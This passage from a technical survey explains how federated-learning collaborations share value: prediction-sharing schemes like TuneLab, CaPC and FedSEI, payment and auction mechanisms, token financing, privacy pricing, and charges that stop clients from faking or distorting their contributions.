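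Benchling calls the arrangement "give-to-get", but the published terms don't offer more to companies that give more than the minimum. A company that contributes 10,000 results appears to get the same starter pack as one that contributes 1,000. The minimum deters the most blatant free riders, but it gives partners no reason to contribute their best data. Asking for experimental protocols helps a little, because Lilly can see how a company got its results.

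Lilly can be relaxed about this because its own data are most of what attracts partners. If 75 partners each gave 1,000 results a year, they would supply 75,000, while Lilly started with data on hundreds of thousands of molecules. If one partner left, Lilly would lose about 1% of the partners' yearly results, and the partner would lose access to the model's predictions. By contrast, any of the five owners of the OpenFold3 model could have stopped its training.

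Lilly estimated at launch that more than 90% of TuneLab participants would benefit, but neither Lilly nor its suppliers appear to have published a before-and-after comparison. A useful test would check whether Lilly's original models beat a biotech's own, which seems likely for a company with little data, and whether the models get better as partners train them. If they don't get better, the benefit to partners comes from free access to Lilly's original models rather than from federated learning. The growth in partners is evidence that biotechs find the offer attractive, though they might join just to try it, since access is free.

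### Hospitals that label one another's scans

TuneLab depends on one company with far more data than the rest. Clients with similar amounts of data could instead exchange predictions. With CaPC, a method that Choquette-Choo and colleagues published in 2021, each client keeps its own model and uses the others' predictions to improve it.

Suppose hospital C has a scan that it can't label:

1. C encrypts the scan and sends it to the other hospitals.
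2. Each of them runs its own model on the encrypted scan. None can see the scan or read its own model's answer.
3. The hospitals' answers go, still in disguised form, into a vote. A separate party, the privacy guardian, helps to count the votes and adds random noise to the totals.
4. C learns only which label won. It adds the scan and the label to its training data and later retrains its own model.

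The encryption hides C's patient from the other hospitals. The noise protects the other hospitals' patients, because C might otherwise learn something about their training data from the exact votes. The clients can also use different types of model, which would suit hospitals that have already bought different systems.

CaPC needs a fairly large group. If 40 of 50 hospitals vote for pneumonia, noise of a few votes won't change the result, but if only A and B vote, the same noise could easily decide it. Every answer also uses up some of the privacy budget, so the group can answer only a limited number of questions before the protection becomes too weak. Predictions usually take little compute, but this limit makes them scarce, so the hospitals would have to decide who gets them.

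If C leaves the group, it loses access to new labels but keeps the model it trained on the old ones. This is a considerable advantage over TuneLab for a client worried about depending on a host.

### Separate models that answer together

*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that never retrain. Each has a finished model that it regards as a trade secret, and they collaborate only when a client asks a question, by combining their models' answers. That client should get the combined answer without seeing anyone's model, and the model owners should not see the question or one another's answers.

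FedSEI hides the models and the client's input by splitting every number in them into random pieces. To hide the number 7 from three computers, a client could send them 12, −9 and 4. The pieces add up to 7, but no single piece reveals it. If each computer doubles its piece, the new pieces add up to 14, so together they have doubled the number without reassembling it. The owners split their models' parameters in the same way, and the client splits its input. The computers run the models on the pieces, average the models' answers and return the pieces of the result, which only the client can put together.

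The secrecy holds unless all the computers pool their pieces, and each owner can run one of them to prevent that. But every computer has to finish its part, so if one owner withdraws or has a power cut, nobody gets predictions. Seo and colleagues also assume that the owners follow the procedure, so nothing in FedSEI prevents an owner from supplying a worthless model.

#### How long an answer takes

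Adding hidden numbers is easy, but comparing them takes many messages back and forth between computers. Neural networks make these comparisons constantly, so the distance between the computers greatly affects how long the computation takes. Seo and colleagues timed three computers combining three models, using a small image network (LeNet) and a larger one (ResNet-18).

| Location of the computers | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
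|---|---|---|
| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 1 second | 19 seconds |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 28 seconds | 2 minutes 11 seconds |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 4 minutes 23 seconds | 18 minutes |

Without the protection, small image models answered in a few thousandths of a second on a laptop. The cloud machines in this test were small and cheap, so a real federation could answer faster, though faster processors wouldn't reduce the delay caused by the distance to Seoul. A hospital could wait two minutes for a second opinion on a difficult scan, but a bank couldn't hold a card payment for that long. A drug company checking a million molecules one after another, at two minutes and eleven seconds each, would need more than four years.

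#### When the combined answer is worse

The wait is worthwhile only if the group's prediction is more accurate than the client's own. Seo and colleagues tested this by dividing small photographs in ten classes among five clients, varying how much the mix of classes differed between clients. Each client trained a LeNet on its own share, and the group's prediction was a plain average of the five models' predictions.

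| How much the clients' data differed | Average client's accuracy | Best client's accuracy | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 23.7% | 40.5% | 28.6% |
| Strongly | 28.5% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| Moderately | 36.5% | 41.5% | 57.3% |
| Slightly | 41.4% | 50.3% | 60.3% |
| Hardly at all | 56.0% | 58.0% | 61.8% |

Collaboration helped most when the clients' data differed moderately. The best client then gained almost 16 points, because the others had data on classes that it lacked. When the data was nearly identical, the clients could add little to one another's predictions, and the best client gained less than four points. When the differences were extreme, most of the models had never been trained on the correct class and outvoted the one that had, although this result varied a lot between runs.

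An average that weighted models by how their confidence rose and fell together helped in the extreme case, reaching 45.3%, but it needs a large batch of questions to work out the weights. The problem didn't appear on a task with a hundred classes and a larger network, where the plain average was twice as accurate as the best client even when the clients' data differed extremely.

These results probably overstate the group's advantage over a client's own model, because the test covered all the classes evenly. A hospital that mostly treats children will mostly need predictions for children's scans, and its own model should do better on those than on scans of patients in general. Before joining, the hospital should compare its own model with the group's predictions on its own patients.

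#### Paying for answers when nobody knows which was right

The client that asks a question normally doesn't know the answer, so the group can't simply pay the models that were right. Seo and colleagues tested three rules that need no correct labels:

- Equal shares: every model gets the same.
- Confidence: a model earns more when it is surer of its answers.
- Agreement: a model earns more when its answer matches the group's.

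The confidence rule measures how spread out a model's prediction is. The model's uncertainty is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability it gives each possible class, and it earns e^(−H) points for that question. A model that is certain earns 1 point, and one that splits its probability evenly between two diagnoses earns ½, whichever diagnosis is correct.

To judge the rules, Seo and colleagues used labels that the rules themselves could not see. They took each model's accuracy, divided by the total for all the models, as the share it deserved. If m is that share and r is the share it received,

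fairness = 1 − ½ × Σ |r − m|

Suppose A, B and C deserve 40%, 40% and 20%. Equal shares have a fairness score of 1 − ½ × (0.067 + 0.067 + 0.133) = 0.87. If C's model is overconfident and the confidence rule gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, the score drops to 0.80, which is less fair than sharing equally without measuring anything.

In an experiment with five clients, the three rules (equal shares, confidence and agreement) were about equally fair when the clients' data were similar, and equal shares were often good enough. As the data diverged, every rule became less fair. The confidence and agreement rules were sometimes fairer than equal shares, but they could also be less fair when the differences were extreme. A model trained on only three classes will confidently assign every input to one of them, and the confidence rule rewards that confidence.

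Agreement undervalues rare cases, much as cosine similarity does. If A and B both misread a rare case and C gets it right, the group's answer will usually follow A and B, so they get paid and C doesn't. Even the accuracy standard may undervalue C, since a model with low overall accuracy can be the only one that recognises a rare disease. Seo and colleagues raise this doubt and suggest that payment should perhaps depend on how much a model influences the group's decision. Influence alone would also be a poor standard, because a model can strongly influence the decision and be wrong.

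The right answer often arrives later. A bank finds out which transactions were fraudulent when customers complain, and a hospital gets the biopsy result. The group could hold back part of the payment until then and score the models on past questions. The scoring would also have to use hidden pieces, or the owners would see one another's predictions. Unequal payments can also leak information. If C earns more whenever the questions concern lung scans, the others will work out that C has strong data on them.

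For now, FedSEI pays equal shares through an automatic contract on a blockchain. The client deposits a fee, and the contract releases it when the client submits signatures from all the computers. But the client already has its answer by then, so it may not bother to submit them. Seo and colleagues suggest requiring a larger deposit and returning the extra only once the client completes the payment. A client that deposits €15 for a €10 answer would then lose €5 if it didn't submit the signatures.

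### Sharing out a million predictions

In a simpler scheme, the three hospitals that trained a model together could host it jointly, allow a million predictions a year, and divide these in proportion to the Shapley values of 32, 32 and 26 from the earlier example. But a hospital's contribution has little to do with how many scans it needs to read.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 355,556 | 355,556 | 288,889 |
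| Predictions needed | 600,000 | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| Left over or missing | −244,444 | +5,556 | +238,889 |

A runs out of predictions in early August if it reads the same number of scans every day, while C has almost six times as many as it can use. Doubling C's quota would be worth nothing to it, so the quota gives C, the hospital with the rare cases, no reason to collect more of them. Letting C save its unused predictions for next year would only add to its surplus.

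Raising the total number of predictions doesn't help much either. For A's share to cover its needs, the hospitals would have to allow 1,687,500 predictions, and 687,500 of them would go unused.

The hospitals could let C and B sell their spare predictions, which are just enough to cover A's shortage. At 20 cents each, A would pay €47,778 to C and €1,111 to B. If A would otherwise pay an outside company 40 cents per scan, it saves about €49,000, and C gets something for its rare cases. The coordinator could also settle the difference in cash at the end of the year, charging hospitals that went over their quotas and paying those that stayed under. That would be simpler with only three hospitals, because A and C would not have to negotiate a price every year. In both versions, C's real reward is money, and the hospitals use predictions only to calculate the amount.

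Charging for predictions beyond a client's limit makes more sense than refusing them, unless computing is expensive or each answer uses up a privacy budget, as in CaPC. If running the model costs one cent per scan, refusing A's last 244,444 scans would save the federation about €2,400 and leave many patients without a second reading.

TuneLab already works partly this way. Its tokens measure computing, so a model that needs more computing uses more tokens, and a company that runs out can buy more. Revvity's terms have no provision for selling unused tokens, so a biotech in C's position would get nothing for them. The hospitals could also copy TuneLab's flat minimum, giving each member all the predictions it needs for its own patients once it has contributed a set amount. That would solve A's problem, but C would again have no reason to contribute more than the minimum.

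### Depending on the host

A client that receives only predictions has to stay on good terms with the host, unlike a client with its own copy of the model. Drug Discovery News warns that TuneLab may bind biotechs more closely to Lilly, and that Lilly could gain influence over which early drug candidates look promising if its models became the industry standard. With 75 partners, TuneLab is still some way from that, but it could plausibly get there because more partners should improve the models, which should then attract more partners.

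The host can charge a client more over time if the client stops maintaining its own model. Suppose the host's predictions save a biotech €80,000 a year in laboratory work, and the biotech's own model would save it €50,000. If the host charges more than €30,000 a year, the biotech is better off using its own model. Three years later, the biotech's modeller has left and nobody has updated the old code. The biotech's own model would now save it almost nothing, so the host can charge almost €80,000 a year for the same service. The biotech should have kept its model in working order, or negotiated a price limit before it stopped maintaining it.

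The predictions can change as well as the price. When the federation partner distributes a new TuneLab model, a molecule that the old model rated safe may be rated risky by the new one, even though nobody has done another experiment. A chemist comparing candidates needs to score all of them with the same version. A contract should therefore let clients keep using the old version for a while after an update, and require notice before the service ends. For a hospital, it could also require the host to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral party, who would release it if the host closed down.

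### What queries give away

A drug company's queries can be more sensitive than its training data, because a thousand queries about similar molecules show what it is working on now rather than years ago. If Lilly could see its partners' queries, it would learn a lot about what its future competitors are developing. TuneLab's private areas are meant to prevent this, and a biotech with a valuable secret would be very unlikely to join without them.

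A supplier still has to count the tokens, so it can probably see how heavily a company uses each model, even if it never looks at a molecule. A competitor would be interested in a sudden jump in antibody predictions. The contract should cover these usage records as well as the queries, and Goodwin advises companies to have it state exactly what a host may keep or learn.

### Copying a model from its answers

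Withholding the weights from clients doesn't fully protect the model, because a client can collect many predictions and train its own model to imitate them. The imitation will copy some of the original's mistakes and may do badly on cases the client never asked about, but it could be good enough that the client no longer needs the original.

It could also be cheap, since a prediction here costs 20 cents, while labelling a record in the earlier example cost hospital A €1 and hospital B €4. B could have the shared model label 10,000 scans for €2,000 instead of paying its specialists €40,000. CaPC encourages clients to do this, because the others agreed to it and the noise limits what each answer reveals. In a federation that sells predictions, the same behaviour undermines sales and the incentive to label anything by hand.

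A host can limit the damage by returning a plain answer rather than detailed probabilities, capping the number of queries and looking for unusual patterns. But plain answers leave out how sure the model is, which doctors want to know. A cap would have to allow the 600,000 predictions a year that A legitimately needs, which are more than enough to train a decent imitation. Looking for patterns requires the host to see the queries, so it can't detect copying this way if the hospitals hide their scans from it, as in FedSEI.

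Contracts have to provide much of the model's protection. Goodwin points out that trade secret law does not stop a customer from reverse engineering a model unless the contract forbids it, and that the contract should also say whether a client may use the model's answers to train a competing model. For twenty named hospitals, a contractual ban and a cap on queries are probably enough. A ban is nearly useless with anonymous clients, because a client that has reached its cap or broken the rules can open another account.

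## Paying with money or credits

A client may have no use for a better model or for predictions. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a company that trains a commercial model on its customers' devices. The training uses the customers' computing power, but they may not care about the model, so the company has to offer them something they can use elsewhere, usually cash.

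Cash also helps when clients face costs early, because the benefits of taking part are often delayed and uncertain, as Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya note. When a federation builds a model for an outside buyer, it earns cash, so cash is the natural thing to share. To pay clients in cash, the coordinator has to set the amount and find the money.

### Posting a price

Suppose a coordinator needs two clients, and four could do the work equally well at costs of €3,000, €5,000, €8,000 and €12,000. It can announce a price and see who accepts. A price of €4,000 attracts one client, €6,000 attracts two and €9,000 attracts three. If the coordinator knew the costs, it would offer each client just over €5,000 and pay about €10,000 in total.

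Economists call this a Stackelberg game. One party moves first, the others choose their best response, and the first mover works out those responses before setting its terms. In Luo and colleagues' version, each client also decides how much to do. It chooses the probability q of joining any given round, receives P × q, and bears a cost of c × q². If it has no interest in the model, its best choice is

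q = P / (2c)

up to the most it can manage. At a price of 50, a client with c = 50 joins half the rounds and one with c = 100 joins a quarter.

The coordinator can correct for uneven participation by counting the second client's updates four times as heavily when it joins. This makes the average right over many rounds, but training becomes erratic if a client rarely joins. The coordinator therefore offers more to clients with higher costs, other things being equal. It would have to offer the second client 100 to get it to join half the rounds. The coordinator offers less to a client that wants the model for itself, and a client that wants the model badly enough has to pay the coordinator.

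Luo and colleagues tested this on 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), using invented costs and values. On handwritten digits, training with individual prices reached a target accuracy in 69% less time than training with a single price and the same budget. But they assume that the coordinator knows each client's costs and how much each client values the model. In practice, clients would have an incentive to claim high costs and no interest in the model.

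In other posted-price schemes, the parties choose different things. In *FEDBUD* (2026), clients respond to the payment by choosing how many examples to use at a time and how much privacy to give up. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the coordinator finds the best reward for each possible number of rounds, then picks the cheapest combination.

### Offering a menu to clients with hidden costs

If the coordinator doesn't know each client's costs, it can offer several contracts and let each client choose one. Suppose labeling a record costs some hospitals €1 and others €2, and nobody outside a hospital knows its cost.

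| Contract | Payment | Low-cost hospital gains | High-cost hospital gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 2,000 records | €4,000 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Label 6,000 records | €8,000 | €2,000 | −€4,000 |

The high-cost hospital takes the small contract. The low-cost hospital would profit equally from either contract, so one extra euro is enough to make it choose the large one. If the coordinator offered only €7,000 for the large contract, the low-cost hospital would pretend to have high costs and take the small one. The coordinator pays €2,000 more than the work costs because it can't tell which hospital has low costs.

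The coordinator can pay low-cost hospitals less by making the small contract less attractive to them. If that contract covers 1,000 records for €2,000, a low-cost hospital gains only €1,000 by pretending to have high costs, so the large contract can pay €7,000. The coordinator saves €1,000 on each low-cost hospital but gets half as many records from each high-cost one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many hospitals of each kind there are, which the coordinator still needs to know roughly.

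### Auctioning two places

In a reverse auction, clients bid the payment they would accept, and the lowest bids win. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe this as the most common type of auction in federated learning.

The four clients with costs of 3, 5, 8 and 12 now bid for the two places. The coordinator accepts the two lowest bids and pays both winners the lowest losing bid. If each client bids its true cost, the clients with costs 3 and 5 win and each receives 8. The client with cost 5 might bid more in the hope of a higher payment.

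| It bids | Winners (by cost) | It receives | It gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, its true cost | 3 and 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

A bid of 7 changes nothing, because another client's bid sets the payment. A bid of 9 loses the place to the client with cost 8. Bidding too low doesn't help either. If the client with cost 8 bid 4 to get in, the lowest losing bid would be 5, so that client would be paid 5 and lose 3. This kind of auction is a truthful mechanism, meaning that no client gains by misreporting its cost. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) uses much the same argument to prove this property for a more complicated auction, showing that a false bid earns the client less if it changes the selection and the same amount otherwise.

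The payment of 8 follows a general rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which pays each winner the amount by which its participation reduces the other clients' total cost. Without the client whose cost is 5, the cheapest pair would cost 3 + 8 = 11. With that client, the only other cost is the other winner's 3, so the client receives 11 − 3 = 8.

The coordinator pays 16 for work that costs 8. If it instead paid each winner its own bid, the winners would each try to bid just under 8, and the coordinator would save almost nothing if they guessed well.

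A more serious problem is that the lowest bidders may have the least useful data. Suppose the client with cost 12 has rare cases that make it worth 10 more to the coordinator than any other client. The coordinator can announce before bidding that it will subtract 10 from that client's bid. The adjusted bids are then 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the clients with costs 12 and 3 win. The lowest losing bid is 5, so the coordinator pays 5 to the client with cost 3 and 5 + 10 = 15 to the client with rare cases. Clients still do best by bidding their true costs, but the winners and payments now depend on the figure of 10, which would have to come from a pilot or an earlier contribution score.

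Bidders can also collude. If the client with cost 8 agrees to bid 12, it still loses, but the two winners each receive 12 instead of 8 and can pay it a share of their combined gain of 8. Four hospitals whose directors know each other could easily arrange this, so an auction suits a large pool of clients better than a small group of institutions.

### Where the money comes from

#### Buyers of the model

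The most obvious source of money is a buyer who wants the model but doesn't train it. SWAN, the payment scheme in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, passes these buyers' payments on to the clients that train it.

Suppose five hospitals each value the model at 10, and training costs each participant 6. If two train and three buy, the total value after costs is 50 − 12 = 38, or 7.6 per hospital. SWAN sets the price at 2.4 and the reward for training at 3.6, so each buyer keeps 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 and each trainer keeps 10 − 6 + 3.6 = 7.6. The three buyers pay 7.2 in total, which equals the two trainers' combined reward. Under SWAN's formula, any departure from the best combination of trainers and buyers lowers everyone's payoff, so no hospital gains by switching.

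Having every client train isn't always best, even apart from the cost. In one test with digits, five clients with 300 images each trained first, and then clients with 50 each joined. The model got worse until four of the small clients had joined, then began to improve. A small client in that position may help the federation more by buying than by training.

On 20 Raspberry Pis, SWAN raised total welfare by up to 352% compared with the best possible result when only clients that train get the model. In the same test, it cut the money the platform had to add by 93%. On photographs divided unevenly among clients, the welfare gain was about 90% to 110%. Much of the gain presumably comes from giving the model to more clients, since it can be copied for free. The tests had no real buyers, and they assumed that cutting the model's error by 5% more than doubles its value. The scheme also assumes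 that a client that stays out gets nothing. In the five-hospital example, a hospital with its own model worth 8 would refuse to train or buy.

#### Clients that value the model more

A federation without outside buyers can charge the members that want the model most. *Prior-Independent Auctions for the Demand Side of Federated Learning* (Haupt and Mugunthan, 2021) explains that under the VCG rule everyone would pay zero, because the rule charges each winner for the harm its winning does to others, and giving one more client a copy of the model harms nobody.

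The proposed alternative pairs each client at random with another and compares what the best available model would be worth to each. Suppose client A bids €6,000 per percentage point of accuracy and would gain 2 points, while its partner bids €3,000 and would gain 3. The model is worth €12,000 to A and €9,000 to the partner, so A gets it and pays €9,000. A's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, which limits the temptation to bid low.

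A client paired with a keener one doesn't get the best model in that round, even though giving it a copy would cost nothing. This is wasteful, but the auction couldn't raise money without it, because nobody would pay for a model that the coordinator gave to everyone. Haupt and Mugunthan simulated three clients and found that some false bids were profitable, though bids close to the truth did about as well as any similar bid. They also assume that clients have similar data, use all of it, and don't care what model anyone else gets, which makes the method a poor fit for rival banks.

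#### Transfers between clients

Members can also pay each other, with no money entering or leaving the federation. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two rules for such payments.

The externality mechanism reimburses each client for its data costs and charges it for the data it benefits from, at the value of a little more data to that client. Take hospital A from the earlier labelling example, which pays €1 per record, and two hospitals like B, which pay €4. Together they do best if A labels about 17,300 records and the others label none. A is reimbursed €17,300, and each of the three pays about €5,770. All three then net about €88,500, compared with €80,000 for A and €60,000 for each of the others on their own. A labels more than it would for itself alone because the others share the bill. (The paper's proofs assume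 that every client supplies some data, so this is a simplified case.)

The Shapley mechanism sets payments so that the value of a client's model plus its payment equals its Shapley value. Alkarmi and colleagues compared the two mechanisms on total welfare, on whether each client does at least as well as it would alone, and on reciprocity. They measure reciprocity by dividing what each client gets by its Shapley value and taking the lowest result, so a score of 1 means that no client gets less than its Shapley value.

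| | Externality mechanism | Shapley mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | The highest possible | Lower, because clients supply too much data |
| Does every client gain by joining? | Yes, if nobody's data harm another client's model | Yes if clients are alike, but not always otherwise |
| Reciprocity in two tests with differing clients | 0.801 and 0.678 | 1 and 1 |

Clients collect excess data because the Shapley value averages over groups. Suppose three hospitals have 10,000 records each, and one of them, A, considers labelling another thousand. The federation already has 30,000 records, so the new ones would be worth only about €320 to the three hospitals together. But A's Shapley value rises by about €1,250, because it also counts what the new records would add if A were alone or had one partner, when data are scarcer. If labelling costs €1,000, A goes ahead and the group loses €680.

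The low reciprocity of the externality mechanism could cause arguments. In the test that scored 0.678, one client received more than three times its Shapley value while another received about two thirds. Every client may still be better off than it would be alone, and Alkarmi and colleagues consider that a reasonable trade, but a hospital that supplied the best data might disagree.

The evidence comes from calculations and from training with three simulated clients that had 400 images of digits each. At a moderate data cost, some clients left under the Shapley mechanism, although in theory they should have stayed because all three had similar data. Real accuracy probably doesn't follow the smooth curve assumed in the theory. The externality mechanism also requires clients to exchange proposed amounts and prices, and Alkarmi and colleagues computed the outcome this exchange should reach but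 gave no procedure for reaching it. For a few hospitals with lawyers, negotiating cost reimbursement directly seems more practical.

### Paying clients before the income arrives

A federation may wait a year for its first licence fee. *A Fairness-Aware Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning* (Yu et al., 2020) proposes paying clients in instalments. As money comes in, the coordinator divides it among clients according to what each contributes, how much each is still owed and how long each has been waiting.

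Suppose hospitals A and B are each owed €40,000, and the first €30,000 arrives after A has waited twelve months and B three. Splitting it in proportion to debt gives each €15,000. Multiplying each debt by the months waited, then splitting in proportion to the results, gives A €24,000 and B €6,000. Agreeing on the weights early matters more than their exact values, because a client that sees newer members paid first may leave.

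Instalments divide late income fairly, but they don't remove the risk that it never comes. With a 20% chance of no income, a promise of €40,000 is worth €32,000 on average. The coordinator would have to promise €50,000 to cover a cost of €40,000, and a hospital short of cash might still refuse. The coordinator could pay part of the reward at the start, if it has the money.

In *WallStreetFeds*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) suggest raising the money from investors. When a client joins a for-profit federation, it creates tokens that entitle their holders to the client's future rewards. The client can keep or sell these tokens, much as a company sells shares, though buyers get no vote.

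Suppose three clients expect to divide €900,000 equally over 100 rounds. Each client's tokens should bring in €3,000 a round, or €300,000 in total. If client C sells half of its tokens before training, it could raise up to €150,000 to buy computers, less whatever discount investors want for the risk. The same tokens would be worth at most €75,000 after 50 rounds and nothing after the last round.

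An automated market would set the price of the tokens. In the simplest version, it holds a pool of tokens and cash and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool has 1,000 tokens and €10,000, a buyer of 100 tokens pays about €1,111, because 900 × €11,111 roughly equals 1,000 × €10,000. Each purchase raises the price of the next token.

Geimer and colleagues argue that this would help a failing startup that has useful data but can't wait years for rewards. But a client that sells its rewards also loses much of its incentive to work. If C has sold 80% of its tokens, and €10,000 of labelling would raise its rewards by €30,000, C keeps only €6,000 of the increase, so it won't do the labelling. Investors should expect this and pay less, or insist that C keep a large share of its tokens. Regulators may also treat such tokens as securities. Geimer and colleagues leave the legal questions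 and a working prototype to later work, so nobody has yet tested the design, even in simulation.

### Credits that buy the next model

A coordinator without cash can issue credits that clients spend inside the federation. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) uses such credits to discourage clients from adding too much privacy noise to their updates.

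Each client chooses its privacy budget ε. A larger ε means less noise and earns the client more tokens, which it needs to buy the new shared model. In the simplest version, tokens last one round, and a client that chooses the required ε earns exactly enough to buy the next model. A client that adds more noise can't afford the model, and the rules bar it from training on an old one. A client that adds less noise gives up more privacy for spare tokens that expire. All clients that stay therefore choose the required ε, and the coordinator doesn't need to know how much each one values its privacy.

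Clients stay only while the improvement from one round is worth more to them than the privacy they lose in it. Since models improve quickly at first and slowly later, asking clients to give up too much privacy makes them leave before training ends. In a simulation with three clients, they quit after round 10 when the required privacy loss (ε) was 25, stayed until round 42 when it was 17, and stayed for all 50 rounds when it was 15.

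Pagoti and colleagues kept ten clients in training longer by splitting them into two groups that trained in alternate rounds. Each client therefore got two rounds of improvement for one round of privacy loss. With ε at 20, all ten stayed, whereas training collapsed at round 28 when every client trained in every round.

These thresholds depend on formulas for value and cost that Pagoti and colleagues chose. Even the strictest of the three settings, ε = 15, offers little formal privacy. An update can be more than three million times more likely with one set of data than with another, and the privacy loss adds up over rounds.

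The scheme also trusts clients to report their noise honestly. Pagoti and colleagues argue that lying is unlikely because no money is at stake and a noisier model hurts everyone, including the liar. This isn't very convincing because the tokens buy something of value and one client among ten may barely affect the model. Credits can't replace cash for a client that doesn't want the model, because there is nothing else to spend them on.

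### Paying for lost privacy

*JSAM* pays clients money for the same loss of privacy. A client's privacy cost is c × ε, where ε is the privacy loss and c is the client's sensitivity to it. Each client reports its c, and the coordinator decides how often to select the client, how much privacy to buy from it and what to pay. The coordinator pays each client once for the whole training period, because it has to fix the number of rounds in advance to calculate the noise.

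Clients could exaggerate their sensitivity to get more money, so the coordinator sets payments by the same logic as the auction. Suppose it buys ε = 2 from every client that reports a c of 3 or less, and pays each of them 3 × 2 = 6. A client with c = 1 loses 2 in privacy, so its net gain is 4. Reporting 2.9 wouldn't raise its payment, and if it reported 4, it wouldn't be paid at all. In the full scheme, the coordinator buys less privacy as the reported c rises, and the payment formula adds up what the client could have earned at each higher report.

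Because of these extra payments, the coordinator has to treat clients as more expensive than they are. In the simulations, where sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it treats each client's sensitivity, c, as twice its true value. It selects the least sensitive client most often, treats most of the moderately sensitive ones equally, and leaves out those whose sensitivity is above a cut-off. Of 100 simulated clients, it used 27 when it spent 1.32 units of money and 41 when it spent 3.45.

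*JSAM* improved accuracy on digits and small photographs by up to 15% over existing methods when the budget was small. The advantage disappeared with a large budget. On evenly mixed photographs, *JSAM* reached 77.37% accuracy, compared with 77.45% for a method that selected all clients equally often.

*Privacy as Commodity* (2026) points out that clients can lie about ε as well as their sensitivity, since their cost depends on both. It therefore requires an auction in which clients gain nothing from either lie and total payments stay within the coordinator's budget.

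Leaving out the clients most concerned about privacy saves money, but they may have data that nobody else has. A clinic that treats HIV or addiction has good reason to charge more for the privacy it gives up, and a model trained without its data could serve its patients badly. For a medical model, the coordinator should reserve places for such clinics and pay them more, even if adding a few ordinary hospitals would raise average accuracy for less money.

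## Keeping clients honest about data and effort

If a client's reward depends on its contribution, the client has a reason to fake that contribution. The coordinator can't check by inspecting the data, which stay with the client, so it has to judge from record counts, updates and how well the model works.

### What clients can fake

A false record count can raise a client's pay, as in the earlier example of copied records, and it also changes the model. In the first example of a training round, hospital A had 9,000 scans and a parameter of 0.60, hospital B had 1,000 scans and a parameter of 0.20, and the weighted average was 0.56. If B claims 9,000 scans too, the coordinator weights the two parameters equally and gets 0.40, which pulls the model towards B's patients. The coordinator might notice that B trains too fast for 9,000 scans, but B can avoid this by waiting before it replies.

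A client can also skip the training. If it sends back the model it received, its update is zero, which is easy to spot. A more careful free rider repeats the last combined update with some random noise added. The model often moves in much the same direction from one round to the next, so this fake could get a good cosine score. To catch it, the server could send a suspected client a slightly damaged model, since honest training should repair part of the damage and a recycled update won't.

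Other clients train properly and then alter the result. They may exaggerate an update to get a model that suits them, or add noise to spoil the model for a rival.

| What the client does | What the coordinator would notice | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates its record count | Training too fast for the claimed number | Some clients have faster computers |
| Sends an update without training | A zero update, or one much like the last combined update | Honest updates also resemble earlier ones |
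| Uses copied or poor data | Little improvement on test data, or a worse result | A client with common cases also adds little |
| Exaggerates its update | An unusually long update | Unusual patients also produce long updates |
| Spoils the model | An update far from the average | So do rare cases and privacy noise |

An update's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Clients that exaggerate

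A client can gain from sending a false update even if it has no rivals. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which four clients train a model that is a single number. Their ideal values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client's error counts three times as much as the others'. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the first client triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94. The first client's error falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third's doubles from 1.69 to 3.39. The other two clients' errors also fall, but the total error rises.

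Chakarov and colleagues discourage this with a payment in every round:

1. The coordinator squares the length of each client's update.
2. It subtracts the average squared length of the other clients' updates.
3. It multiplies the result by a constant, C. The client pays this amount, or receives it if it is negative.

If three clients send updates of length 1, nobody pays. If one client triples its update, it pays (9 − 1) × C = 8C and the other two receive 4C each, so the coordinator breaks even. Tripling an update multiplies its squared length by nine but its effect on the model by only three, so a large enough C makes exaggeration unprofitable.

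They prove that when everyone else is honest, a client can gain very little by lying, and the update that benefits it most is close to the honest one. The proof assumes that each client's error has a single lowest point and that a small change in the model never causes a jump in its value to a client. In tests on handwritten characters, tweets and lines from Shakespeare, they divided the data among three clients and let one multiply its updates by up to three. Without the charge, exaggerating benefited the client, though only slightly on the tweets. A large enough charge removed the gain.

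The rule also assumes that clients never shrink their updates. A free rider that sends a zero update would receive money from the clients that trained, so the coordinator needs a separate check for effort. Honest clients can also lose money. When the four-client model has settled at 1.25, the third client honestly sends the longest update and has to pay about 17C in each further round.

### Rivals who spoil the model

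A client that competes with the others may want the shared model to be bad for them. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, estimate an average, and each company's own data give the right answer, 10. A reports 16, so the coordinator announces an average of 12. A knows that its lie added 2, so it subtracts 2 and gets 10, while B and C are left with 12.

A loses nothing by this, so it would do even better by reporting 100. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) proves that a game of this kind has no equilibrium in which every client's distortion is bounded. As long as clients give the shared estimate any weight, a rival gains by distorting it more.

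Their remedy is to charge each client C times the squared distance between its report and the average, and to share that money equally among the others. The squared distances here are 16 for A and 4 each for B and C. A pays 16C and gets back 4C, a net cost of 12C. If it values the damage at the square of its rivals' error, which is 4, lying loses it money whenever C is above 1/3. For N clients, the general condition is

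C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

With ten clients, C only has to exceed 1/80, because one client's lie moves the average less.

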